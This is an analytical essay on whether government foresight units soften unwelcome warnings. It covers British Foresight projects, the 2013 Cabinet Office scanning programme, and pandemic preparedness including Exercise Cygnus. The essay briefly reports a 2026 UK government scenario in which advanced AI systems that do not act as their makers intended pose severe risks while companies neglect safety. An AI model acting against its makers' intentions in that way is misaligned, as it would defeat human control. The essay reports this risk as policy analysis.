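# Do government horizon-scanning units become less willing to warn? The record in Britain, the EU, Finland and Singapore, and what it means for AI safety institutes

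## What horizon-scanning units do, and how a warning can be lost

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities that current policy does not cover. The modern practice grew out of the Second World War, when the American military began to study how technological, demographic and political trends might affect the fighting. It has since spread to civilian ministries in much of the rich world. Many governments now have a foresight unit, a permanent team that scans, builds scenarios or writes long-range assessments for a government or parliament. Since 2023 several have added AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks.

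All these bodies have to report unwelcome news as part of their job, and most of them report it to the people who pay their salaries and approve their publications. Critics have long suspected that a unit in this position becomes less willing to warn. The usual reply is that nobody would listen to a unit in any other position. Both may be true, which is one reason the question has been hard to settle.

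### What the units produce, and for whom

Scanning is usually the first of several steps. A team looks for developments at the margins of current thinking, often in new technology, and passes the promising ones on for closer study. *Foresight in governments* (Dreyer and Stang, 2013), a survey of twenty-two countries, describes the tools used next. In the Delphi method, selected experts answer rounds of questionnaires until their predictions converge. In trend impact analysis, analysts extend a historical trend and then consider which unprecedented events could change it. The results commonly feed into scenarios, a small set of different futures that planners can use to test a policy.

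The best-known horizon-scanning report is probably *Global Trends*, which the US National Intelligence Council publishes every four years, between the presidential election and the inauguration. Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes a similar report, *Global Strategic Trends*, and a 2020 New Zealand law requires the head of each government department to write an unclassified long-term briefing every three years. The readers are ministers, senior officials and their policy teams, military planners who must buy equipment decades ahead, and sometimes parliament and the public. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study by the School of International Futures for the British government, found that most units care more about involving policy-makers in the exercise than about the reports. Much of that involvement happens in conversation and leaves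 little written record.

Very little of this output reads as a warning. A danger tends to appear as one scenario among several or as an item in a list of trends, and somebody has to decide whether to single it out and say that it is likely and serious enough to act on now.

The units differ most in who controls them. An embedded unit advises a government that controls its staff, budget and publications. Policy Horizons Canada, which answers to a committee of senior departmental officials, is a clear example. An arm's-length body is also publicly funded, but a law or charter stops ministers from interfering with its findings. Finland's futures fund Sitra, which reports to parliament, has this kind of protection. Parliamentary units serve the legislature. The OECD, the policy organisation of mostly wealthy states, gives Finland's and Lithuania's Committees for the Future as examples. The US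 Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, opened a foresight centre in 2018.

Many bodies don't fit neatly into any of these categories. France Stratégie is considered autonomous but reports directly to the prime minister. The WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, sits inside the ministry but is formally independent of it. *Policy research under pressure* examines this unusual arrangement. Embedding is a matter of degree, so it helps to ask separately who hires, who pays and who approves the text.

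The worry about embedding is that a unit will be captured, meaning that its output will bend towards the interests of those it depends on. Capture is political when the unit depends on ministers. An AI institute that needs companies to lend it their models is also open to industry capture. Capture would make a unit less willing to warn. Willingness to warn here means how readily a unit states a danger it has grounds to believe in when its funders don't welcome the statement. A unit that looks hard, finds nothing and says so is therefore no less willing to warn. Warning of a danger that a minister already wants to spend money on doesn't demonstrate willingness, because the minister welcomes the warning.

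### Five stages at which a warning can fail

Between a danger and a decision lie five stages, and a warning can disappear at any of them.

1. Choice of topic. The unit never looks. A reviewer in The American Interest (2007) recalled intelligence products that too often answered "safe" questions, on the level of "whither Germany?".
2. Drafting. The unit sees the danger and writes it down softly, for instance by setting out several readings of the evidence as equally plausible when its analysts think one of them far likelier.
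3. Clearance. Officials or ministers must approve the text before it leaves the unit, and they cut it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, recalls a general in Baghdad in 2005 who sat down at the young analyst's laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks, an hour before speaking to the president.
4. Release. The text survives but never reaches readers beyond those who commissioned it. In 2002 and 2003 the American public heard the intelligence case against Iraq while the analysts' dissents stayed classified.
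5. Uptake. Readers get the warning, and no decision, budget or law changes in any traceable way. Pandemics had stood on governments' risk registers for years when COVID-19 found those governments unprepared.

"Erosion" means something different at each stage. When choosing topics and drafting, staff may censor themselves, softening or omitting a finding without being told to because they anticipate the reaction. Interference from above appears at clearance and release, when other people handle the text. A warning can also fail at uptake without the unit having become any less willing to give it.

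Safeguards cover the stages unevenly too. The Dutch code of research integrity, one of the standards used in the WODC study, requires independence from the first plan of a project to its final report, except that a client may help to choose the subject. That exception is reasonable, since a ministry ought to be able to ask its researchers about its own problems. But it leaves a gap at the stage when a warning is easiest to prevent, because nobody has yet written anything that would need suppressing.

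### The dependence theory

One theory holds that a unit that depends on ministers becomes less willing to give them unwelcome warnings. In its strongest form, the theory doesn't require anyone to make threats or act in bad faith. Rovner, in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, starts from the fact that advisers and ministers meet repeatedly. An intelligence chief who delivers a hard judgement today may be refused a hearing next month on a more important matter, so it seems prudent to tone this one down. Rovner calls the result "soft politicization" and quotes the political scientist Richard Betts on why it tempts honest officials. Betts condemns pandering, but is less sure about the official who would rather not "poke a policymaker in the eye" and words a negative view gently so that it gets a fairer hearing. Each such decision is defensible on its own, but a unit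 that makes the same choice every time has stopped warning, even though it could not say when.

Ministers need not give an order either. Curlee, drawing on Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts*, traces most politicisation to leaders who have oversold a policy and now need the analysis to support it. Leaders convey the answer they want by asking about the same subject repeatedly, and by choosing which questions to ask and who gets access. Analysts who give in to this pressure can tell themselves they were persuaded.

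Foresight units are also more vulnerable to cuts than most intelligence agencies. Dreyer and Stang found that governments rarely regard foresight as essential work and often cut it when budgets are tight, and that programmes struggle to keep their funding when they leave readers to work out the value for themselves. A small scanning team may close simply because a president loses interest, whereas a large spy agency will survive even a president's anger.

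Rovner thinks that softening its judgments does not win an agency the influence it hopes for, and offers two directors of central intelligence as evidence. In 1969 Richard Helms brought published estimates of a new Soviet missile into line with the Nixon administration's claims, despite the doubts of many analysts, because he expected to lose the argument and feared lasting damage to his agency. The White House shut the agency out of high-level discussions anyway and dismissed Helms in 1972. George Tenet helped the Bush administration make its public case on Iraq, but after the invasion relations collapsed and he resigned. Rovner chose both cases, and nobody can know how Helms would have fared had he refused, but the cases make it hard to assume that softening works.

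Helms and Tenet both slanted their advice towards *more* alarm, because their patrons wanted support for a missile-defence system and a war, respectively. The literature on politicised intelligence therefore supports the claim that advice shifts towards what patrons want. Where a patron would prefer silence, it also supports the claim that dependent units go quiet. Patrons probably would prefer silence about most of what a scanning unit finds, such as a distant cost or an awkward gap in preparations, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

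Surveys suggest that pressure is common. *Policy research under pressure* reports one of American evaluators, who assess whether public programmes work, in which 42% of 950 respondents had met pressure to misrepresent findings. In another, of 205 British academics who had done research for the government, only 17% said they had felt no pressure from officials. The study of the WODC distinguishes between being pressed and yielding, using a scheme borrowed from a group at the London School of Economics. The relationship is servitude if the government presses researchers and they yield, resistance if it presses and they hold firm, and collegiality if neither happens. It is docility if researchers yield without being pressed, perhaps with the next contract in mind.

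At the WODC, a research centre inside the Dutch ministry it was assessing, officials pressured researchers at every phase of the work, and in most cases the researchers resisted. This is evidence against any simple version of the dependence theory. It is somewhat weaker evidence because the Dutch had taken unusual care to protect the centre, and a unit without those protections could do worse.

### The access theory

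According to the opposing theory, ministers ignore most warnings but heed those from people they know, so critics who worry about independence are focusing on the wrong stage of the process. Sherman Kent, the founder of modern American intelligence analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance from policymakers. Decades later Robert Gates, who ran the CIA, warned that policymakers don't read analysis that is detached from their questions.

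Foresight units' work seems to have little effect on policy. Martijn van der Steen and Mark van Twist, who studied Dutch policy organisations, concluded in 2013 that knowledge about the future was largely absent from policy-making despite a great many studies of it. Priebe, Veit and Warnke (2024), in *Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions*, look for the cause in the way ministries work. One department drafts a policy and the others check the draft for threats to their own interests, so the result is a compromise that can ignore things they all know. An outside report has little chance of influencing this process, whereas civil servants in the ministries know when to raise a point, how to word it and which current problem to connect it to. Fobé and Brans (2013), in *Policy-oriented foresight as evidence for policy making*, compared several foresight exercises and likewise found that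 the involvement of policy-makers helped to explain whether anyone used the results.

Research on warnings of war supports the same conclusion. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues that the warning itself can be a problem, which the common view overlooks by blaming recipients. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, for example, still lists limited political will among the main reasons why early warnings fail. According to Meyer and Otto, signs of trouble are plentiful but real warnings are rarer, and a source's credibility and relationship with the recipient affect whether a warning persuades. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) goes further, arguing that earlier scholars over-counted warnings. In most of the documents they counted, the text was not presented as a warning, or the warning was heavily hedged or buried in routine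 reporting.

Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, describes the most effective warners as people who know decision-makers personally, have a good track record, understand decision-makers' agendas and broadly share their political outlook. Decision-makers hear many warnings, usually tied to a request for money, so officials learn to look for the interest behind each one. They already trust the motives of a close colleague. On this view, a unit inside government may do more good than an independent institute whose blunt reports go unread, even if the unit's public writing is mild.

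The case is strong, but some of its evidence counts against it. Self-censorship would also produce heavy hedging, and a reader of the finished document cannot tell whether its author was timid or uncertain. The fifth item on Meyer's list is willingness to take professional risks, and one of the examples is Mukesh Kapila, a senior official who risked his career and reputation by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004. He gave up his access rather than using it. A shared outlook can also be a drawback, since people who think like the minister may miss what the minister misses. A committee of British MPs raised this fear in 2014 when it applied the phrase "echo chamber" to a government scanning programme. *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) covers insiders in three states and three international bodies with a declared commitment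 to preventing conflict. Trust and good presentation may count for much less with a government that does not want to know.

An agency's concern about being believed can also distort its warnings, even when ministers don't interfere. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* presents a mathematical model of a public agency that has private information about repeated threats and wants to be believed both now and in future. The agency plays dangers down when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high, and passes on everything it knows only when its reputation is in between. An arm's-length body also has a reputation to protect, so independence from ministers would not by itself make it candid.

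### What silence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows where a loss of willingness to warn would do damage. Suppose a government faces 1,000 possible dangers over the years, of which 200 are real. An independent unit warns of 90% of the real dangers and raises a false alarm over 10% of the others. An embedded unit, which is more cautious about warning, warns of 50% of the real dangers and raises a false alarm over 5% of the others.

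| | Independent unit | Embedded unit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real dangers | 180 | 100 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 |
| Silences where the danger is real | 20 | 100 |
| Silences where there is no danger | 720 | 760 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 69% | 71% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 2.7% | 11.6% |

The last two rows follow by division. The independent unit is wrong in 20 of its 740 silences, or 2.7%, and the embedded unit in 100 of its 860, or 11.6%. A warning is nearly equally reliable from either unit, because the embedded unit has cut its false alarms about as sharply as its true ones. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on the ratio of the true-warning rate to the false-alarm rate, which is nine to one for the independent unit and ten to one for the embedded unit.

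So erosion mainly makes a unit's silence less reliable as a sign of safety. A minister can trust a warning from the embedded unit as much as any other, but one who treats its silence like an independent unit's will underestimate the likelihood of danger by a factor of more than four. The people who rely on a unit seldom think about its silences, so they would have little occasion to notice the change.

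This assumes that caution reduces both false alarms and true warnings. If pressure reduced only the true warnings, and the embedded unit's false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, its warnings would become less informative too. The chance of danger would drop to 56% after a warning and would be 12.2% after silence.

The same table can also illustrate the access theory. If ministers act on 30% of the independent unit's warnings and 60% of the embedded unit's, the independent unit gets action on 54 real dangers and the embedded unit on 60, even though the embedded unit missed half of the real dangers. In general, the embedded unit gets action on more real dangers if ministers act on its warnings more than 1.8 times as often (90 divided by 50). Much of the disagreement between the two theories is about whether the real ratio is above or below such a figure. But ministers' trust in a unit doesn't help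 parliament, the press or a hospital planning its stocks, which have to rely on what the unit publishes, even when it leaves out a real danger.

### Why the evidence is thin

A reader who knew a unit's true rates could correct for them and treat its silence as an 11.6% risk, but nobody knows the rates. There is no trace of the warnings an analyst decided not to write or the topics the unit never chose. Outsiders also can't see blunt advice given in private, so they can't distinguish a unit that publishes bland reports but speaks frankly to its minister from one that has become less willing to warn.

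The cases of suppression we know about are the ones that leaked. The WODC affair began in December 2017, when a television report said officials had interfered with research on the ministry's own soft-drugs policy. The minister ordered an inquiry only after that report. The inquiry set up a hotline, interviewed staff and surveyed 673 people, but even with that much access it could miss some of the ministry's influence, because it asked about cases in which pressure had made a researcher change a study *against their conviction*. Someone who had quietly adopted the ministry's view, or had guessed it in advance and felt no pressure, would truthfully have answered no.

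Leaks are also more likely to expose crude politicisation than subtle forms. Direct manipulation is the easiest form to recognise, as Curlee notes, because it leaves evidence, and it is perhaps the rarest. An accusation proves little, since analysts and policymakers readily accuse each other of politicisation when they merely disagree. Hindsight has the opposite effect to secrecy. After a disaster, people search the files, find a paragraph that fits and call it an ignored warning, while similar paragraphs about disasters that never happened go unnoticed. The record therefore overstates how often ministers ignored clear warnings and understates how often nobody gave one.

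Lost warnings sometimes leave evidence. A draft can surface that differs from the published version, two bodies at different distances from government can assess the same danger, or a government can move a unit, which lets researchers compare its work before and after. Official economic forecasts provide better evidence because each can eventually be checked against an outcome, and researchers have used them to measure the bias.

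## Britain's foresight unit and the Cabinet Office scanning programme

Britain has had a foresight programme inside government since 1994, and it has moved between departments several times. Academics examined it in 2008 and MPs did so in 2014, so there is more evidence than usual about what happened to its warnings.

### From technology panels to a science office

The foresight programme began as a way to set priorities for research. After the 1992 election the government created an Office of Science and Technology in the Cabinet Office, close to the Prime Minister. *WP 1*, a review of national foresight programmes, describes foresight as one of the new office's tools for gathering information and coordinating what ministries spent on science. The office launched the programme in 1994. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997),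 the first phase involved many thousands of people and produced fifteen panel reports. King (2003), then the government's chief scientific adviser, counted 92 reports from the first two rounds, produced by up to 40 officials and another 500 people on panels and task forces.

The programme later left the Cabinet Office. By 1997 the President of the Board of Trade, the minister for industry, had ordered an audit of it, and Hansard (1998) records that a group of ministers then took over supervising the programme. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Looking into the future* (2006) places a Horizon Scanning Centre in the renamed science office, the Office of Science and Innovation, within the Department of Trade and Industry. A 2008 assessment places the foresight unit in that department's successor, the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform. By 2014 the unit belonged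 to the Government Office for Science, then in a different business department. That office is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

In 2002 a few large projects replaced the broad panels. Each covered the decades ahead and was backed by the chief scientific adviser's authority. Most of what outsiders know about the programme's effects comes from these projects.

### Floods and obesity

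Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, assessed eight of them. They interviewed fifty people, surveyed researchers and users, and counted references on government, university and press websites. The foresight unit paid for the study, so its praise deserves some caution. But the study was originally confidential, and some of the anonymous interviewees were very rude about the research.

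*Future Flooding* (2004) warned that if flood policy stayed as it was, annual losses could reach £14 billion by the 2050s and £27 billion by the 2080s in the worst of its four scenarios. A mix of engineering, financial incentives and other measures could hold the damage to about £2 billion a year. Extra engineered defences would cost around £70 billion over eighty years.

Officials responsible for flooding were delighted with the report. Serious floods in 2000 had alarmed the government, and the environment department was already working towards a strategy and needed numbers to take to the Treasury. "We grasped it to our bosom and loved it to death," one senior official said. The strategy, *Making Space for Water*, came out in March 2005 and took up the report's mix of measures. The Treasury also raised flood spending to £800 million, though Dunleavy and colleagues give this as a yearly figure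 in one place and a three-year total in another. The flooding project was the only one of the eight to have a visible effect on a Treasury decision, though one official put Foresight's share of the influence on policy at 30 to 40%.

The Treasury had the most reason to dislike the report, since it would have to pay. One academic recalled that the team had presented the results in a "deliberately confusing" way to avoid alarming the Treasury, by an unspoken agreement between the two sides. This is a single anonymous recollection from a passage about how the government presented the new funding, so the academic may have confused the two presentations. If the recollection is accurate, the flood project team softened a warning during drafting without being ordered to. Officials later expected the true cost to be about twice what the study had predicted, although nobody suggested that the team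 had lowered its estimates on purpose.

*Tackling Obesities* (2007) looked forty years ahead and warned that obesity had many social causes and no single cure, so the health department could not deal with it alone. It also came at a good time, because the health department and the Prime Minister's office were already working on food policy. A cross-government strategy followed within three months, some of the project's lead researchers sat on the panels that guided it, and a new National Obesity Observatory received £784,000 a year. The government adopted the topic and much of the analysis, but was slower to accept the unwelcome call for other departments to change what they did. Public health experts told Dunleavy and colleagues that responsibility had returned to the health department, where hospitals, clinicians and drug companies had more influence than advocates of prevention.

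Neither project is a very good test of willingness to warn, because in each case a department wanted the warning. The record is less flattering for more politically awkward work. Researchers on a transport project said that the unit tended to "bat away" journalists' questions about road charging, leaving the academics to answer for themselves. Another researcher said that nobody had forbidden a statement, but that criticism had led to the removal of "one or two lines". Some interviewees had felt pressure over which academics to choose, or had changed the tone of findings to avoid political trouble. Such cases were few, and most of the researchers considered them a normal part of such work.

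Some officials thought the unit was bolder because it was inside government but outside the department whose policy it was studying, so it could float ideas that the department could not. One researcher explained that a long horizon also helped, because a report about fifteen years from now doesn't threaten anyone's immediate plans. However, the long horizon also makes unwelcome findings easier to put off.

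Many of the projects had little effect. Dunleavy and colleagues struggled to find major results in government for four of the eight, which covered cognitive systems, brain science, online trust and the electromagnetic spectrum. A researcher on the transport project said that the transport department had built the project's scenarios into its business planning, but Dunleavy and colleagues could find nobody at the department to confirm this. In a few cases, a major department had openly refused to take part.

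### The Day review

In 2012 Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and the government's most senior official, was concerned that departments were not coordinating their long-term planning. He asked Jon Day to find out what horizon scanning the civil service was doing and how well it was doing it. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. For the Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning*, he consulted senior officials, policy-makers and horizon scanners through workshops, questionnaires and meetings, and looked at his committee's procedures as a possible model.

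Day found no shortage of skilled people, despite expecting one. About twenty departments and agencies scanned regularly, often very well, but few knew what the others were doing. Scanners usually set their own tasks, with no particular reader in mind. They wrote long reports that rarely explained what a finding meant for policy and then, as Day told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), essentially passed them on without following up.

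Governments had tried to fix this before. In a history attached to his review, Day concluded that the earlier attempts had lacked "enduring success". He told the MPs more bluntly that a senior academic had counted nine or ten attempts since the 1950s and that "they had all failed". The count is second-hand, but one recent attempt, a network of futures analysts that began meeting in 2004, closed in 2010 because officials found it unwieldy.

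Day's diagnosis fits the access theory, although he also recorded a belief that leaders ignore scanning when they are not open to challenge. His remedy left most of the challenging to the leaders. A Cabinet Secretary's Advisory Group, made up of the heads of several departments, would commission the work and question the results. A group of directors, known as GOSH, sat below it, and below them "communities of interest" from the departments did the analysis. Day recommended adding one outsider, a non-executive director, to the top group. Heywood had still not appointed one by January 2014.

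The government launched the programme in July 2013. Its first five topics were emerging technologies, emerging economies, resource supply, demographic change and young people's social attitudes. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), Heywood recalled that a minister had asked for the first topic and that the other four had more or less come from a discussion among ten or twelve department heads. Oliver Letwin, the minister who had just taken charge, told the MPs that the exercise was "mainly about opportunities", because the National Security Council and the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, already covered risks.

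That division of labour was sensible, but the people choosing what to scan came from the departments that a bad result would embarrass. Day expected the focus to depend largely on "the political context and the individuals who are driving it". He would judge the programme by its effect on policy, and Heywood said that if it changed nothing, "we will quietly pack up and move on". A team working on those terms has a reason to prefer subjects its readers already like. But not every topic was comfortable. The work on resources looked at what would happen if foreign states restricted their exports, and led to a standing group of directors from across Whitehall.

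### An echo chamber and a marginal unit

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on the programme in May 2014. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" (*Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views*, 2014). The new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. The programme had no web page of its own and had published nothing when Day gave evidence the previous December, although he said the presumption was in favour of publication. The committee blamed these failings partly on poor planning and weak oversight by ministers.

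The committee also complained that the Foresight unit, which it considered excellent, had only a marginal role in the new programme. It blamed the unit's limited influence on its location in the business department, and again asked the government to move the whole Government Office for Science to the Cabinet Office. It could not understand why ministers accepted the case for coordinating horizon scanning from the centre of government but rejected the same case for science.

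The government refused to move the science office in its reply, which the Science and Technology Committee printed in July in *Government horizon scanning* (2014). Ministers saw advantages in keeping the office near the teams that dealt with universities and industry, and pointed out that Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, already reported directly to the Cabinet Secretary. They offered closer links instead. In March, before the committee reported, Heywood had merged the Cabinet Office's scanning secretariat with the science office's Horizon Scanning Centre, and Walport was to chair GOSH jointly with Day.

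The government conceded more on outside challenge, at least on paper. It listed the outsiders it had already consulted, including the Royal Society, BP and the polling company Ipsos MORI. In the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014), officials promised to ask experts to challenge analysis as it developed and to help define new topics. They also promised a web page and publications later in the year. But the minutes of the two senior groups would stay private, because early discussions were speculative and officials needed to speak freely.

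The committee thought the Cabinet Office programme was too close to government and the Foresight unit was not close enough. These complaints are compatible because outsiders can help early on, by raising subjects that officials would rather avoid and objecting to timid drafts, while closeness helps later, when somebody has to persuade a department to act. A unit could have both advantages if it sat in the Cabinet Office, had outside members and published its work, which is roughly what the committee wanted. Without the outside members and publication, the move would have put the Foresight unit under the officials whose programme the committee had just criticised.

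The committee's view that the unit was weak because of its location is also doubtful. Heywood agreed that "brilliant" Foresight reports had not always changed policy, and the School of International Futures also favoured units close to the centre of government. But all eight projects that Dunleavy and colleagues studied came from the same programme, outside the Cabinet Office. *Future Flooding* changed a budget and the study of the electromagnetic spectrum changed very little, so location cannot account for the difference. Recent floods and a department that wanted the answer explain it better. A more central location might still have increased the projects' average influence.

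In his evidence, Letwin made a distinction that mattered more for warnings than the address did. The government would publish evidence and scenarios as openly as it could, but would decide case by case whether to publish departments' assessments of how prepared they were and what they planned to change. There are good reasons for this, including Letwin's point that other countries and companies would be reading. But a government can usually tolerate the publication of a danger. A finding that it is unprepared is more embarrassing, and the policy allowed the government to withhold such findings.

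### The risks and scenarios of 2025 and 2026

Two recent publications fall largely on the public side. The Cabinet Office and the science office jointly released the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 slow-moving risks, from antimicrobial resistance to the power of global technology companies, and complements the National Risk Register, which deals with sudden emergencies. The teams consulted officials and outside experts to choose the risks, then tested their evidence with academics and government departments, so the method partly addresses the 2014 complaint.

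The analysis is a serious document that acknowledges the country is not safe. Its sharpest criticism of government is in the foreword, where Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, blames "years of underinvestment in public services" for making the COVID-19 pandemic worse. His party had been out of office for most of those years. The analysis is more careful about present policy. It gives examples of measures against each risk but notes that these may not represent current government policy, and it says policy-makers will receive tailored versions.

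One of the 26 risks, end-to-end encryption, has no chapter. Such encryption prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. It is listed with an asterisk, and a note describes the analysis of its effects as "under review". The note cites national security and public safety as the reasons it is important, but does not explain the delay. Encryption protects ordinary users and also obstructs the police, so almost any assessment would have annoyed somebody in government. The asterisk at least shows readers that something is missing. Biodiversity loss does have a chapter, although the government held back a separate assessment of ecosystem collapse in the same year.

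The Government Office for Science is blunter about the danger in its work on artificial intelligence. It began with a paper on the risks of the most advanced models, consulting more than fifty experts between April and September 2023. Its fuller set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025. Fifteen months is a long delay in this field, but readers may have lost less than the dates suggest, because the earlier paper had already sketched possible futures to 2030.

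The new edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, came out in June 2026. The office wrote it with the science department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's AI safety institute. One key finding is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In the most extreme of its five scenarios, AI outperforms human experts at nearly every mental task, companies and countries neglect safety as they race each other, and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks. These are strong warnings. The office renamed one of its main uncertainties from "Safety" to "Security", as the government had done with the institute in 2025, but the new heading still covers whether humans can keep control of AI.

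Two choices of method limit what a minister can learn from the scenarios about the government's own record. The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their policies against the scenarios. This is normal practice for scenarios, and the reason is a good one, but a reader learns that AI might be catastrophic without learning whether current policy makes that more or less likely. *Future Flooding* also began from a future without new measures, but it then estimated the cost of leaving policy unchanged and compared it with the cost of acting, so readers could see that existing policy was inadequate. The AI scenarios leave that comparison to the departments, which may never publish it.

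Most of the warnings known to have failed did so after Foresight published them, when departments either did nothing or, as with obesity, took only the convenient half. There is less evidence that warnings were lost in drafting. A few passages were softened and some figures may have been deliberately obscure, but no interviewee described a minister striking a danger out of a Foresight report at clearance. However, published reports that nobody acts on are easy to count, whereas a subject that a dozen department heads never thought to raise leaves no record. From 2013 the Cabinet Office programme let those officials choose the topics and kept their discussions private. If Britain's scanners became less willing to warn after that, the change would be hardest to see in the choice of topics. Losses at release are easier to identify: the missing encryption chapter, and the judgements about preparedness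 that Letwin would not promise to make public.

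## Britain's pandemic planning before 2020

Outsiders can rarely tell which dangers officials never discussed. Britain's pandemic planning is a partial exception, because after Covid-19 a public inquiry could compel officials to testify and hand over documents. The inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, took more than 200 witness statements on preparedness alone. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had been badly unprepared. The evidence it gathered makes it possible to distinguish a failure to warn from a failure to act on warnings.

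Officials did warn of a pandemic. In 2006 the Foresight programme, then twelve years old, published *Infectious Diseases: Preparing for the Future*, which looked ten to twenty-five years ahead. Its contributors expected new diseases to keep emerging, many of them from animals, and wanted better systems for detecting them early. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. One of the first briefing notes Matt Hancock received as health secretary in July 2018 included this assessment. It put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year and the deaths in a bad pandemic at 750,000.

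### How the risk assessment worked

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, compiled a classified National Risk Assessment of emergencies that might strike within five years. From 2008 it also published a version for the public, the National Risk Register. In 2019 it merged the classified assessment with a longer-range assessment of security risks.

Officials judged each risk by its likelihood and its impact. They could not do this for every form an emergency might take, so they grouped similar risks and wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group. Each scenario had to be severe but plausible, meet a minimum likelihood and represent the consequences of the whole group. Departments then planned for these scenarios.

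The 3% annual figure came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century. It implies a chance of about 14% over five years. That is high for something that could kill so many people, so influenza's ranking was justified. The problem was the scenario for other new diseases.

| Assessment | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the scenario for other new diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
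| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the right-hand column on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that public health measures had contained. The health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had said that another such outbreak was likely, but that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The department nevertheless used SARS as the only model, which produced a figure of about 200 deaths. Anyone planning from the table would have concluded that only influenza could overwhelm the country.

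The scenarios also affected what officials thought they could do about a disease. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus, and planners concentrated on coping with mass illness rather than preventing it. The smaller scenario assumed that contact tracing would work. Nobody planned for a virus that spread as widely as influenza but needed the methods used against SARS. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed, because he thought a country also needs a plan for when containment fails.

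Some insiders saw the weaknesses. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the Prime Minister in October 2013 that departments were inconsistent in using the assessment to prevent emergencies. He raised the point with Cabinet Office officials twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record". His successor, Patrick Vallance, complained in July 2019 that the method did not properly capture how one risk can set off another. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat, agreed to explore this. She told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her team did not have the staff to write several pandemic scenarios.

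Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments also referred repeatedly to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, never received it and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing the seventh week of an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The imagined virus affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Thirteen departments, the health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part.

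Officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. Hunt refused, and officials had to write new rules for such decisions.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) drew 22 lessons. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them. The report found that command structures were sound, but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Public Health England was an agency of the health department, which had commissioned the report, so an embedded body was warning its own department about the country's highest-ranked risk.

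Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. They agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics and to look at more radical ways of slowing a virus. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting referred to the report's central conclusion. The ministerial committee never met again. A board of officials took over the work but left all three ideas out of its plan. Hancock found the board's existence "reassuring", but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when many of its staff were preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Brexit explains only part of the delay, because the board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018.

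By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations. An official told the inquiry that it had partly completed another eight and had not completed about six "at all". But East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) recounts an interview that April in which Hancock said he had been told that all the recommendations had been implemented. In October a government statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), said that ministers had accepted all 22 and "acted on each". This is hard to reconcile with the June figures unless "acted on" includes starting work. Some of the finished work was useful, including a draft bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act.

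Few people could check these claims, because the government had not published the report. The health department had refused a freedom of information request, saying it needed secrecy to develop policy. That reason would be odd if the recommendations had already been carried out. *The Guardian* published a leaked copy in May 2020. The government published the official version in *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020) on 20 October, four years after the exercise. Two campaigners, quoted in Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020), said it was the same text as the leak and still lacked the full findings.

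The report's distribution list included all the local emergency partnerships. But private care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from it, and the Local Government Association obtained a copy only because another body took legal action.

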